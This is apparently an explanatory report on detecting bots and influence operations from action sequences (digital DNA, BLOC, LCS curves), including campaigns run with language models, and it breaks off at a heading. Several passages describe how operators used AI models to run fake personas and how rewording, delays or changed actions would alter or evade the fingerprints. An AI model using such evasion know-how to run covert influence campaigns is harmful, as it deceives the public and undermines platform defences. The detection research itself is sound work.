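# Behavioural sequence fingerprinting of social media accounts: can it detect influence operations run with language models?

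## Social bots, influence operations and language models

Behavioural sequence fingerprinting is a family of methods for detecting deceptive social media accounts from the order of their actions. An analyst writes each account's posts, replies and reposts as a string of letters, much as a biologist writes DNA, and then looks for strings that are suspiciously similar or regular. Researchers based mainly in Italy developed the idea around 2016 to catch scripted accounts on Twitter, now X. People who run such accounts can now use a large language model, a program that produces fluent text on request, to do the writing and sometimes to choose the actions. Whether the method still detects these accounts depends on whether the model only writes the text or also chooses the actions.

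### Bots, trolls and campaigns

In this report, a social bot is a social media account whose actions are fully or partly automated, the wide sense used in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023). *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) adds that a social bot must interact with people and try to emulate them, though it counts simple news feeds and customer-service responders among the harmless kinds. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) reports that the field still had no agreed definition after ten years of research. Computer scientists tended to focus on the degree of automation, and social scientists on the political use. "Cyborgs", accounts that a person and a program run together, are hard to classify.

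The choice of definition affects measured results. An annotator may label a cyborg "human" because it can answer a message. A detector built to find partial automation will flag that account, which is correct by the detector's definition, but the evaluation will record a false alarm. Cresci and colleagues give this as one reason published error rates for bot detectors are hard to compare.

A troll account is a deceptive account that a person runs as part of a campaign. It may involve no automation, in which case even a perfect bot detector would not flag it.

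Bots and trolls both serve influence operations, which are organised, usually covert campaigns to shape what a public believes or discusses. Russia's operations now rarely try to change beliefs and aim instead at what people talk about, according to *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) collects the platforms' own definitions, which differ over who has to be behind a campaign. In 2018, Twitter reserved "information operation" for manipulation that it could reliably attribute to a government or a state-linked actor. TikTok's 2023 definition of a covert influence operation has no such condition and covers networks of accounts that work together to mislead people or the platform's systems and that try to steer public discussion. A private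 firm that runs fake accounts to sway a political debate meets TikTok's definition but may well not meet Twitter's.

Coordinated behaviour is the broadest of these terms. Mannocci and colleagues define it as two or more actors performing activities to achieve goals. This definition does not require deceit, so it includes the organisers of the 2011 Arab Spring protests, who coordinated through social media. Facebook added deceit in 2018 with its category of "coordinated inauthentic behavior", and a year later it made fake accounts central to the definition. In 2021 it created a separate category for networks of mostly authentic users who organise to cause harm. A botnet, a set of bots that one operator creates and controls, is a special case of coordination. An outside researcher can usually observe the activities but has to infer the goals, so a botnet and an enthusiastic fan club can be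 difficult to tell apart.

### Why judging accounts one at a time stopped working

Most early detectors were supervised classifiers. Researchers collected accounts already labelled human or bot, computed measurements ("features") for each, and let a standard algorithm learn which values went with which label. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known example, a public service later renamed Botometer. It computes more than a thousand features for a Twitter account, covering its profile and contacts, the timing, wording and emotional tone of its posts, and the network through which they spread. It scores each account separately, which assumes that each bot can be distinguished from a person without comparing it to other accounts.

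Cresci describes the first bots, from before about 2011, as accounts with almost no personal details, few connections and obvious signs of automation. Bots in the second wave had fuller profiles and followed one another to look popular. Those in the third wave, in the mid-2010s, used stolen names and photographs, had thousands of real followers, and posted occasional malicious messages among many neutral ones.

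Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, measured how badly existing defences coped with this third wave. Their data included almost 1,000 accounts that had promoted a candidate in the 2014 Rome mayoral election, plus groups that advertised a phone app and products on Amazon. Twitter had suspended fewer than 5% of the accounts in each of these groups, compared with 73.5% of a batch of fake followers the researchers had bought and 99 of 100 accounts in a crude scam-link group.

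People missed most of the new bots too. The team paid 247 technically competent Twitter users to judge accounts and took the majority verdict of three on each. These recruits recognised 91% of the older bots and 24% of the new ones. The team admitted only people who had passed a screening test that used old-style bots, which somewhat inflates the 91% but not the 24%.

The automatic detectors gave less uniform results. BotOrNot found only 20.8% of the Rome accounts but 95.0% of the Amazon advertisers. Another team's classifier, designed for evasive spammers, found 17.0% and 40.9% respectively. Judging accounts one at a time therefore sometimes worked, but unpredictably, and both detectors did worse on the political bots in the Rome group.

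Methods that compared accounts with one another mostly did much better on the same two test sets. The method based on strings of actions, which the benchmark's creators had invented, found 97.2% of the Rome accounts and 85.8% of the Amazon ones. A second method, which grouped accounts by their use of links, hashtags, mentions and retweets, found 94.4% and 93.5% respectively, but only after the team replaced its clustering step, which had put every account into a single cluster. Another clustering method found barely a third of the bots in either set. Of its 126 features, 95 came from the text of tweets, and the new bots posted much the same text as everybody else, largely famous quotations and retweets of genuine users. Comparing accounts helps only when the analyst compares something the bots have in common because they share a task.

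All of these figures favour detectors that look for common behaviour, because the researchers labelled the new bots by comparing each account with the others and looking for such behaviour.

The way operators use bots, as well as this benchmark, supports comparing groups of accounts. One bot has little effect, so an operator runs many for the same purpose. People acting independently vary more in their behaviour than programs do. A large cluster of accounts that behave almost identically is therefore suspicious, even if each account looks ordinary, and adding more bots makes the cluster easier to find. From about 2012, several teams built detectors based on this reasoning. One of them, SynchroTrap, groups accounts that repeatedly take the same action within the same window of time. In Cresci's count of 236 published detectors, new group-based designs first outnumbered new single-account designs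 in 2018. Cresci also notes that small or loosely coordinated groups leave too little to compare, and that tightly coordinated people can look like bots.

The reasoning assumes that one operator's accounts will behave alike, an assumption that was easy to overlook in 2016. When a single script runs a thousand accounts, they almost inevitably behave alike because they all follow the same program. Using a language model might make one operator's accounts behave less alike.

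### What the model does

A language-model-driven account is one for which a large language model writes the text and sometimes also chooses the actions. The term covers three arrangements, which have very different consequences for a method that analyses sequences of actions.

In the simplest case, the model supplies text to a fixed script. The software still posts at set times and reposts a set list of accounts, but it requests each new sentence from the model instead of taking one from a stock file. Cresci warned in 2020 that bot makers had begun to use GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI models. Every message can now be different, which defeats any search for copied text. The order and timing of the actions still come from the script, so a string that records only the type of each action will be the same with or without the model.

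In other operations, a person posts text that a model has drafted. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used Anthropic's model Claude to produce articles in bulk. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two campaigns that worked through invented journalists and a think tank. When a human operator pastes generated text into an account, the sequence of actions still reflects that person's working hours and distractions. Such an account is a troll account whose operator can produce text faster, so a detector that finds no automation in it is correct.

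Operations are hardest to reason about when the model also decides when and how an account acts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation with more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own political persona. Claude wrote the comments and decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. In the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported that by September 2026 hundreds of AI agents, programs that use a model to operate software and complete tasks, had opened fake accounts and filled them with posts, with minimal human involvement.

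A network run with language models may have no script that gives every account the same sequence of actions. Each account instead has a behavioural policy, a set of probabilities for taking each action in each situation, so two personas shown the same post can respond differently. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026), which presents a system that simulates campaigns with up to 100,000 agents, argues that coordinated agents of this kind cannot be identified from isolated messages. This supports examining behaviour over time, but does not show what that behaviour will look like. The accounts may still share a model, a set of instructions, a posting schedule and a client's list of targets, any of which could make their action sequences similar, though tests are needed to measure how similar.

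The operator of an influence operation can combine methods, for example by using a script to repost, a language model to write replies, and a person to run the most valuable accounts.

### Automated, coordinated, generated

Much confusion about "AI bots" comes from conflating whether an account is automated, whether it is coordinated with others, and whether a language model wrote its text. An account can have any combination of these properties.

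| Account | Automated | Coordinated | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A news agency's headline feed | yes | no | no |
| A person who lets a chatbot polish each post | no | no | yes |
| A hobbyist's bot that posts a model's verses | yes | no | yes |
| Fans who agree to repost a song at noon | no | yes | no |
| The Rome election bots of 2014 | yes | yes | no |
| Trolls who paste in a model's drafts | no | yes | yes |
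| The network Anthropic reported in 2025 | yes | yes | yes |

Sequence comparison provides more direct evidence of coordination than of automation. Its inventors also wanted to use it to detect automation, and *Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) treats similarity across large groups "as a proxy for automation". This proxy works when the similar accounts are scripted, but it misleads when they belong to fans who are coordinating their activity. Regularity within one account's sequence is separate evidence of automation and requires no comparison with a group.

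A behavioural fingerprint can show shared control or mechanical regularity, but it cannot by itself show that a language model wrote anything. If someone had rerun the Rome campaign on the same script, with a model writing the posts in place of borrowed quotations, the strings of action types would have been identical. Conversely, when software correctly identifies generated text, the account could still belong either to a campaign or to someone using a model to write in a second language.

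### How researchers score a detector

Detector scores come from a confusion table, which compares the detector's classifications with the known labels. This table gives the results for an early version of sequence fingerprinting, from Cresci and colleagues' *Social Fingerprinting*, tested on a mixture of the Rome bots and genuine users.

| | Flagged as bot | Passed as genuine |
|---|---|---|
| **Actually a bot** | 963 true positives (TP) | 28 false negatives (FN) |
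| **Actually genuine** | 18 false positives (FP) | 924 true negatives (TN) |

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots (TP / (TP + FP) = 963 / 981 = 0.982). Recall is the share of bots that the detector flags (TP / (TP + FN) = 963 / 991 = 0.972). A detector can raise its precision by flagging only the most obvious cases, but this lowers its recall. F1, also called the F-measure, is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.977 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector with very low recall has a low F1 even if its precision is perfect.

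F1 ignores true negatives, so a useless detector can score well. One that flagged every account in the table would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.513 and an F1 of 0.678. Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging two F1 scores, one with bots as the target and one with genuine users as the target. The real detector's macro-F1 is (0.977 + 0.976) / 2 = 0.976. The detector that flags every account gets 0.339, because its F1 on genuine users is zero.

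The Matthews correlation coefficient, MCC, uses all four cells at once:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It equals 1 for perfect agreement with the labels, about 0 for guessing and −1 for complete disagreement. The table gives 0.952.

All of these scores except recall also depend on the share of bots in the test set, which is about half here. One estimate that Cresci cites put bots at 15% of active Twitter accounts in 2017. At that share, if the detector kept the error rates in the table, precision would fall from 0.98 to about 0.90. If only 1% of accounts were bots, it would fall to about 0.34, and about two of every three flagged accounts would belong to genuine users. The error rates of a group method may also change, because with fewer bots there are fewer accounts to match with one another. Cresci and colleagues ran their detector on sets of 5,000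 accounts in which 1% to 10% were bots, and the MCC rose with the share of bots.

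## Turning an account's activity into a string

Before comparing accounts, an analyst has to decide which actions to record and which letter to give each. These choices determine what a detector can find and which of an operator's changes will alter the string.

### Digital DNA

In *Social Fingerprinting*, Cresci and colleagues call an account's string of actions its digital DNA and define it in two steps. The alphabet is a finite set of N distinct letters,

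𝔹 = {B₁, B₂, …, B_N},

in which each letter stands for one kind of action. The sequence is an ordered list of letters from that set,

s = (b₁, b₂, …, bₙ), with every bᵢ in 𝔹,

where bᵢ is the letter for the account's i-th action. The length n = |s| is the number of actions, so a three-letter alphabet can produce a string of any length. A Twitter timeline supplied at most 3,200 tweets, which capped a Twitter string at 3,200 letters.

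The team built three alphabets for Twitter. One records the type of each tweet, and the other two record its "entities", Twitter's term for links, hashtags, mentions of other accounts, and media such as images and videos.

| Alphabet | Letters |
|---|---|
| Tweet type | A = tweet, C = reply, T = retweet |
| Content, three letters | N = no entities, E = entities of one type, X = entities of several types |
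| Content, six letters | N = no entities, U = links, H = hashtags, M = mentions, D = media, X = entities of several types |

Every tweet gets exactly one letter. In the first alphabet, A stands for any tweet that is neither a reply nor a retweet. In the third alphabet, a tweet with four hashtags gets a single H, and a tweet with a hashtag and a link gets an X.

These letters come from the 2017 paper, and all the digital DNA strings below use them. The paper that introduced the idea, by Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2016), *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection*, used T for a reply and C for a retweet, and reused the biological letters A, C, G and T for content. In the software, the documentation, WAFI-CNR's *digitaldna.TwitterDDNASequencer*, lists the 2017 letters, but the program itself, WAFI-CNR's *Source code for digitaldna.twitter_sequencer*,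 writes T for replies and C for retweets. Swapping the two letters in every string doesn't change which strings match, but mixing the conventions can create false matches. For example, an account that only replies, encoded with the 2017 letters, has the same string, CCCC, as an account that only retweets, encoded with the 2016 letters.

Analysts can choose other alphabets. For Facebook, Cresci and colleagues suggest one letter each for comments, likes, shares and mentions. They also considered giving each topic, such as politics or sport, its own letter, but used entities because they were simpler.

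A larger alphabet makes accidental matches rarer. If two accounts picked their letters independently and evenly, their ten-letter strings would match once in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pairs with a three-letter alphabet, and once in about 60 million with a six-letter one. Real accounts do not pick evenly, which makes matches more likely. If two unrelated accounts each retweet 80% of the time and split the rest equally between tweets and replies, they agree at any one position with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, and at all ten with probability 0.66¹⁰, about 1 in 64.

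With a finer alphabet, two bots running the same script stop matching as soon as one attaches a picture. In their 2016 experiments, Cresci and colleagues could separate the Amazon advertisers from genuine users almost perfectly using tweet-type strings, but they found no significant difference between the two groups using the six-letter content strings.

### The same timeline in different words

Suppose an invented account campaigns against a toll on a local bridge and posts ten times in two days. The table counts only the entities it shows and leaves out any mentions the platform adds to replies and retweets.

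| | Time | Action | Type | Content (3) | Content (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 08:00:00 | Tweets "The bridge toll goes up again next week." | A | N | N |
| 2 | Mon 08:00:30 | Retweets a newspaper: "Bridge toll to rise" (link) | T | E | U |
| 3 | Mon 08:05:00 | Replies to a stranger: "Nobody asked the people who use it." | C | N | N |
| 4 | Mon 09:30:00 | Tweets "Enough is enough. #NoToll" | A | E | H |
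| 5 | Mon 09:30:20 | Retweets a driver: "An hour in this queue" (photo) | T | E | D |
| 6 | Mon 12:00:00 | Replies to a friend: "That is not what @BridgeOffice told me." | C | E | M |
| 7 | Mon 12:00:45 | Tweets "The council's own figures" (link) "#NoToll" | A | X | X |
| 8 | Tue 08:00:00 | Tweets "Still no date for a public meeting." | A | N | N |
| 9 | Tue 08:00:30 | Retweets a blogger: "Where does the toll money go?" (link) | T | E | U |
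| 10 | Tue 08:05:00 | Replies to a stranger: "They could have cut the waste instead." | C | N | N |

Now a language model rewrites everything the account posted. The three retweets contain none of the account's own writing, so the account replaces each with a retweet of a differently worded post.

| | Second version | Type | Content (3) | Content (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "From Monday you will pay more to get across the river." | A | N | N |
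| 2 | Retweet: "Drivers face steeper crossing charge" (link) | T | E | U |
| 3 | "Commuters never had a say in any of this." | C | N | N |
| 4 | "We finished paying for that bridge years ago." | A | N | N |
| 5 | Retweet: "Another morning, another tailback" (photo) | T | E | D |
| 6 | "Funny, @BridgeOffice gave me a different answer." | C | E | M |
| 7 | "Read the council's numbers for yourself" (link) | A | E | U |
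| 8 | "When do residents get their hearing? #NoToll" | A | E | H |
| 9 | Retweet: "I followed the toll revenue for a year" (link) | T | E | U |
| 10 | "There were savings to be made first." | C | N | N |

Reading down the columns gives these strings:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet type | ATCATCAATC | ATCATCAATC |
| Content, three letters | NENEEEXNEN | NENNEEEEEN |
| Content, six letters | NUNHDMXNUN | NUNNDMUHUN |

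The tweet-type string stays the same however fluent or varied the new text is, because the software never reads the text. WAFI-CNR's program chooses each tweet's letter using only two fields that Twitter attaches to the tweet: the ID of the user it replies to and the ID of the tweet it reposts. If both fields are empty, the letter is A.

Newer tools that use the same three actions also assign letters entirely from reply and retweet fields. For example, *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a detector aimed at language-model-driven accounts, uses O for an original tweet, R for a retweet and P for a reply.

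A model could still change the string by changing the account's actions, even if the operator thinks of the change as rewriting. For example, replacing the newspaper retweet in row 2 with an original tweet about the same article would make the string begin AAC instead of ATC.

The content strings changed in three places because the second version drops a hashtag from rows 4 and 7 and adds one to row 8. Content letters depend on which kinds of entity a tweet contains, not on its wording. An operator who told the model to keep every link, hashtag, mention and picture in place would leave all three strings unchanged, but could alter the content strings with almost no effort by asking it to vary the hashtags. An alphabet of topics would be even more vulnerable to rewording, since software would have to infer each letter from the words.

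### BLOC: adding pauses and relationships

Digital DNA does not record the time between actions. An account that tweets, retweets and then replies gets the string ATC whether it takes ten seconds or a month. *A language framework for modeling social media account behavior* (Nwala, Flammini and Menczer, 2023) introduced Behavioral Languages for Online Characterization (BLOC), an encoding that keeps some of this timing information. Its action symbols also distinguish friends, Twitter's term for the accounts that an account follows, from strangers.

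| | Friend | Non-friend | Own post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | P | p | π |
| Repost | R | r | ρ |

T stands for a new post, whereas in digital DNA it stands for a retweet, so readers comparing the two could easily confuse them.

The encoder marks pauses with symbols placed between the actions. In the simpler version, it writes a dot when the time between two consecutive actions is at or above a threshold, and nothing when it is below. Nwala and colleagues recommend setting the threshold at a minute or less. The finer version replaces the dot with one of six symbols, depending on whether the pause lasted less than an hour, a day, a week, a month or a year, or longer.

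In one example, NASA's Twitter account replied to an account it did not follow, posted a tweet, and then retweeted another account it did not follow. The BLOC string is p.T.r, where each dot marks a gap of more than a minute between actions. The digital DNA string for the same three tweets is CAT.

BLOC encodes content separately. Each post becomes a group of symbols: t for text, H for a hashtag, M for a mention of a friend, m for a mention of a non-friend, q for a quotation of someone else's post, φ for a quotation of the account's own post, E for a media object, and U for a link. NASA's three tweets become (Emt)(mmt)(mmmmmUt). The last group shows that the retweet mentioned five non-friends and contained a link and text. In six-letter digital DNA the same tweets become XMX, which doesn't show how many mentions each tweet contained or which kinds of entity each X stands for.

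For the bridge-toll account, with a one-minute threshold and only the person in row 6 as a friend, the BLOC action string is

Tr.p.Tr.PT.Tr.p

and rewriting the posts leaves it as it is, provided the account posts at the same times and to the same people. Changing the schedule does alter it. If the first retweet goes out at 08:02 instead of 08:00:30, a dot appears after the first T:

T.r.p.Tr.PT.Tr.p

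The tweet-type string is still ATCATCAATC. An operator needs no language model for this, since a few lines of code can add random delays.

The symbols are coarse, however, so a delay changes the string only when it moves a pause across a threshold. Lengthening the gap before the first reply from four and a half minutes to twenty changes nothing, even with the finer symbols. The published software, anwala's *Behavioral Languages for Online Characterization (BLOC)*, uses different thresholds from the paper, with an extra one at five minutes, so its string would change. It also lets users supply their own symbols. Two BLOC strings are therefore comparable only if the same settings produced them, whether an analyst compares them directly or feeds them to a classifier.

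### Adapting an alphabet to Reddit

Reddit has no retweets. Its users start threads in topic-based communities called subreddits, comment on a thread, or reply to someone's comment. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, adapted both encodings to this structure in a study of 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, an organisation that ran troll accounts. Their alphabet has one symbol for each action:

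- CT: create a thread
- RC: comment on a thread
- PR: reply to a comment

CT corresponds roughly to the A of digital DNA, and no code corresponds to T. RC and PR split replies, which would be a single category on Twitter, into two.

For BLOC, the team kept these three actions and added a symbol for each pause of at least a minute: m for one minute to an hour, h for an hour to a day, d for a day to a week, and w for anything longer. If a user starts a thread, comments on another ten minutes later, and replies to a comment two days after that, the string is CT m RC d PR. The team dropped BLOC's content alphabet because Reddit lacks hashtags, mentions and explicit links between users. They also dropped the distinction between friends and strangers, which left three of the seven action symbols.

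On Reddit, the trolls and ordinary users differed in how long they paused between actions, and a string of only CT, RC and PR would hide this difference. Schneider and colleagues found that the trolls acted again within one minute 25.2% of the time, against 12.8% for ordinary users. The trolls also paused for more than 72 hours after 4.4% of actions, against 1.3% for ordinary users.

### What each encoding throws away

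| Encoding | Keeps | Discards | What alters the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet-type digital DNA | type and order of tweets | words, entities, times, who receives a reply or retweet | different actions or a different order |
| Content digital DNA | kinds of entity in each tweet | words, tweet type, times, number of entities | adding or removing links, hashtags, mentions or media |
| BLOC actions and pauses | type and order of posts, rough pauses, whether the other account is a friend | words, entities, exact times, who the other account is | different actions, pauses that cross a threshold, following new accounts |
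| BLOC content | kinds and number of entities | words, where a link leads, what a hashtag is | adding or removing entities |
| BLOC on Reddit | type and order of posts, rough pauses | words, links, subreddit, who receives a reply | different actions, pauses that cross a threshold |

Some of the discarded information would be strong evidence of coordination. Whenever the candidate in the 2014 Rome election tweeted, all the bots retweeted the message within a few minutes. Their tweet-type strings contain a T for each of those retweets, but not the candidate's name or the time. Social Fingerprinting can detect the connection only indirectly, from long runs of letters that the accounts share. A detector such as SynchroTrap uses the timing directly.

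None of these encodings records what an account argues for. The documentation of anwala's BLOC software compares seven Twitter accounts by their mix of BLOC words, including symbols for changes in behaviour. Fox News and CNN, two American news networks with very different politics, are the most similar pair, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 1 means an identical mix. Both mostly post single tweets that consist of text and a link.

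## Finding groups that share long runs of actions

Once each account is a string, Social Fingerprinting measures how alike the strings are by the length of the longest run of letters they share. Any two people who tweet and retweet will have short runs such as ATT in common. A shared run of several hundred letters is much less likely unless something makes the accounts behave alike, such as a common script.

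### From pairs of accounts to groups

A substring is an unbroken run of letters inside a string, and the longest common substring (LCS) of two strings is the longest run that occurs in both. The run can start at a different position in each string, so a bot that started a week after an otherwise identical one still matches it. But because the run must be unbroken, one extra reply halfway through one of two otherwise identical strings cuts their match roughly in half.

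Comparing accounts two at a time shows which pairs match, but not how many accounts share the same behaviour. Cresci and colleagues therefore solve the k-common substring problem. Given M strings, they find the longest run that occurs in at least k of them, for every k from 2 to M, and call its length LCS[k].

Checking every possible group would take far too long, since 1,000 accounts contain 166 million groups of three alone, so the team uses a data structure called a generalised suffix tree. A suffix is the part of a string from some position to its end, and every substring is the beginning of some suffix. The tree holds the suffixes of all the strings and merges the beginnings they share. Each branching point corresponds to a run of letters, and the suffixes below it belong to the accounts that contain that run. A program can count the accounts below each branching point and keep the longest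 run for each group size. In the team's benchmarks, on a virtual machine with a single 2.1 GHz processor, doubling the number of accounts or the length of the strings roughly doubled the time and memory needed.

### The LCS curve

The LCS curve plots LCS[k] against k. It never rises as k increases, because any run that k accounts share is also a run that k − 1 of them share.

Take six invented accounts with ten actions each, where A is a tweet, C a reply and T a retweet:

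| Account | String |
|---|---|
| 1 | ATTTATTTAC |
| 2 | CATTTATTTA |
| 3 | TATTTATTTC |
| 4 | ACATCCTACA |
| 5 | CCTATAACTC |
| 6 | TCAACTACCT |

The first three accounts follow a cycle of one tweet and three retweets, though they do not all start it at the same point. The others have no obvious pattern.

| k | A longest run in at least k strings | Accounts that contain it | LCS[k] | Change from k − 1 |
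|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ATTTATTTA | 1, 2 | 9 | |
| 3 | ATTTATTT | 1, 2, 3 | 8 | −1 |
| 4 | TAT | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3 | −5 |
| 5 | AT | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | −1 |
| 6 | TA | all six | 2 | 0 |

The curve stays high while the group contains only accounts that follow the cycle, and falls as soon as the group has to include another account.

Real bots produced curves of the same shape on a larger scale. In 2016, Cresci and colleagues found a run of 774 letters that 400 of the Rome election bots shared. The curves for the Rome and Amazon bots stayed high until k approached the size of the whole group, then dropped suddenly. The curve for genuine users fell exponentially and soon reached its lowest values.

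When a set mixes bots with genuine users, Cresci and colleagues interpret a plateau in its curve as a group of accounts with very similar behaviour and a steep drop as the boundary between that group and the rest. A slow decline leaves the status of the accounts uncertain. The curve for the mixed Rome set had drops near 500 and 1,000 accounts, which suggested that the botnet contained subgroups. The curve for the mixed Amazon set had one very steep drop near 400 accounts.

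The curve shows only the longest run at each group size, so one botnet can hide another. If 400 accounts share a run of 774 letters, a separate group of 50 accounts that share 300 letters has no effect on the curve. The smaller group would appear only after the analyst removed the larger one and recomputed the curve. The team suggests ranking the drops by steepness and splitting the set repeatedly, but in its published tests it splits the set only once.

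### Choosing where to cut

A detector has to turn the curve into a list of suspects. The unsupervised version, which needs no labelled accounts, looks for the steepest drop. It computes the discrete derivative of the curve, which is the change from each point to the next:

LCS′[k] = LCS[k] − LCS[k − 1], for k = 3, …, M.

The last column of the table above lists these values. The steepest drop is at k = 4, where the length falls from 8 to 3. The detector cuts just before the drop and flags the three accounts that share the eight-letter run. On real data, the team first smooths the curve because small fluctuations would otherwise produce many minor peaks in the derivative.

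According to its documentation, the Python program that implements the method, WAFI-CNR's *Source code for digitaldna.lcs*, uses the first local maximum from the left, whereas the paper uses the most pronounced peak. A "window" setting, 10 by default, affects both the smoothing and the search for the peak. The program also flags every account in any match listed before the cut, including accounts that do not contain the last of those runs. These details could change the list of suspects considerably when the curve has several plateaux.

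The supervised version uses accounts that people have already labelled. It calculates the MCC for a cut at each point on the curve and keeps the cut with the highest value. Suppose the labels show that, of the six accounts above, only 1, 2 and 3 are bots. Cutting after k = 2 misses one bot and gives an MCC of 0.71. Cutting after k = 4 wrongly flags account 5 and also gives 0.71. Cutting after k = 3 makes no mistakes and gives 1. The detector therefore learns a threshold of eight letters, which it applies to new accounts.

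As the team acknowledges, a threshold learned on one set of accounts may fail on another. One reason is that accounts differ in how much they post. The automatic threshold for the Rome bots was a shared run of about 400 letters, and the supervised threshold was close to that. But the third group of bots in the benchmark by Cresci and colleagues, which promoted a phone app, had posted only 124 tweets each on average. An account with 124 letters can't share a run of 400, however mechanical its behaviour, so the Rome threshold would classify most of that botnet as genuine. Neither test set used to score the method includes these bots.

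The unsupervised version adapts to each new set, but it can flag accounts even when the set contains no bots, because every curve that falls has a steepest drop somewhere. For example, each pair of accounts 4, 5 and 6 above shares a run of four letters, and all three share a run of three, so the rule would flag two unrelated accounts for sharing four letters. To avoid this, the analyst needs to know how long a run unrelated accounts would share anyway.

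### How long a match chance alone produces

Suppose two accounts each have a string of n letters, drawn independently from the same mix of letters. Let p be the probability that a letter picked from one string matches a letter picked from the other. This is the sum of the squared letter frequencies. It is 1/3 for three equally common letters, and 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815 if one letter makes up 90% of the string and the other two 5% each.

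Choose a starting position in each string. The next m letters all agree with probability pᵐ. There are about n² pairs of starting positions, so the expected number of matches of length m is about n²pᵐ. Longer matches are rarer, and this number falls to 1 when

m = 2 ln n / ln(1/p).

For a full Twitter timeline of 3,200 letters, the formula gives about 15 letters for the equal mix and about 79 for the 90/5/5 mix. For the ten-letter strings in the example, it gives about 4, the same number the unrelated accounts shared.

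The formula comes from Arratia and Waterman, who were studying biological DNA, in *An Erdos-Renyi Law with Shifts* (1985). They proved that the length of the longest match, divided by ln n / ln(1/p), approaches 2 as the strings grow. The factor of 2 arises because a match may start at different positions in the two strings. If both runs had to start at the same position, there would be only n possible starting points, and the longest match would be about half as long.

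A limit of this kind is only approximate for strings of a few thousand letters. Arratia, Gordon and Waterman, in *An Extreme Value Theory for Sequence Matching*, derived a closer estimate of the average:

[ln((1 − p)n²) + 0.577] / ln(1/p) − 0.5.

The factor 1 − p corrects for the fact that matches overlap: a run of 20 matching letters also contains two runs of 19. They also estimated how much the longest match varies from one pair of random strings to another. For n = 3,200 the results are:

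| Letter mix | p | Simple formula | Closer estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal thirds | 0.333 | 15 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 80/10/10 | 0.660 | 39 | 37 | 3.1 |
| 90/5/5 | 0.815 | 79 | 73 | 6.3 |
| 98/1/1 | 0.961 | 402 | 335 | 32 |

The length at which a shared run becomes suspicious depends on how often the accounts in a population use each action. A 30-letter match between two particular accounts would be very unlikely to occur by chance if both used the three letters equally often, but it would be unremarkable if both retweeted 80% of the time.

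An LCS curve concerns groups as well as pairs. Karlin and Ost (1988), in *Maximal Length of Common Words Among Random Letter Sequences*, studied the quantity that the curve plots, the longest run common to r or more of a set of random strings. If the letters are independent, its length is about

r ln n / ln(1/pᵣ),

where pᵣ is the sum of the letter frequencies each raised to the power r. With equal letters, the chance match shrinks from 15 letters for two accounts to 11 for three and 8 for ten. With the 90/5/5 mix it hardly shrinks at all, from 79 to 77 for three accounts and still 77 for ten. The long matches in the second case are simply runs of the common letter, and every account has some of those. Accounts that mostly retweet can therefore produce a high, flat curve even if nobody coordinates them.

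These group results hold for a fixed number of strings as the strings get longer. An LCS curve for a large crowd starts higher because its value at k = 2 is the length of the longest match among all the pairs. The 991 Rome accounts form about 490,000 pairs, and repeating the counting argument with that many raises the match expected by chance from 15 letters to about 27 for the equal mix, and from 79 to about 143 for the 90/5/5 mix. The run that 400 of the Rome bots shared is still far longer, at 774 letters. Independent letters would produce such a run by chance only if a single letter made up at least 99% of each string.

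The weakest part of the comparison with real accounts is the assumption that letters are independent, because people act in streaks. Somebody in an argument posts one reply after another, and somebody catching up on the news may retweet ten items in a row. Arratia and Waterman also cover strings in which each letter depends on the one before it. Suppose an account repeats its previous type of action 90% of the time and switches to each of the other two types 5% of the time. Over time it uses A, C and T equally often, and from those frequencies alone, two unrelated accounts of this kind would be expected to share a run of 15 letters. With the streaks included, p in the formula is again 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815, and the expected run is about 79 letters. An analyst who ignored the streaks would take such a long shared run for evidence of shared control.

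Later work covers more complicated kinds of dependence. *On the shortest distance between orbits and the longest common substring problem* (2018) replaces ln(1/p) with the Rényi entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a sequence is. *Shortest distance between multiple orbits and generalized fractal dimensions* (2019) does the same for groups of strings. To apply these results to Twitter, an analyst would have to estimate the entropy from real timelines.

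Comparing suspects with real people avoids some of this difficulty. *Emergent properties, models, and laws of behavioral similarities* (Cresci, Petrocchi and Tesconi, 2019) found that the behaviour of Twitter users was "far from being uniformly random", even though the users seemed to have little in common. The number and extent of the similarities within a group followed a log-normal law, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve, and the paper proposed a new bot detector based on this pattern. A match longer than chance or ordinary habit would produce shows only that the accounts have something in common, which might be a script or an event they were all following.

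The estimate by Arratia and colleagues also extends to runs that match except for a fixed number of wrong letters. For two random 3,200-letter strings in which each letter is equally likely, allowing one mismatch raises the expected longest match from about 14 letters to about 17, and allowing five raises it to about 25. A detector could therefore allow for a few changes to a script and still distinguish a match of several hundred letters from chance.

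### The Rome and Amazon tests

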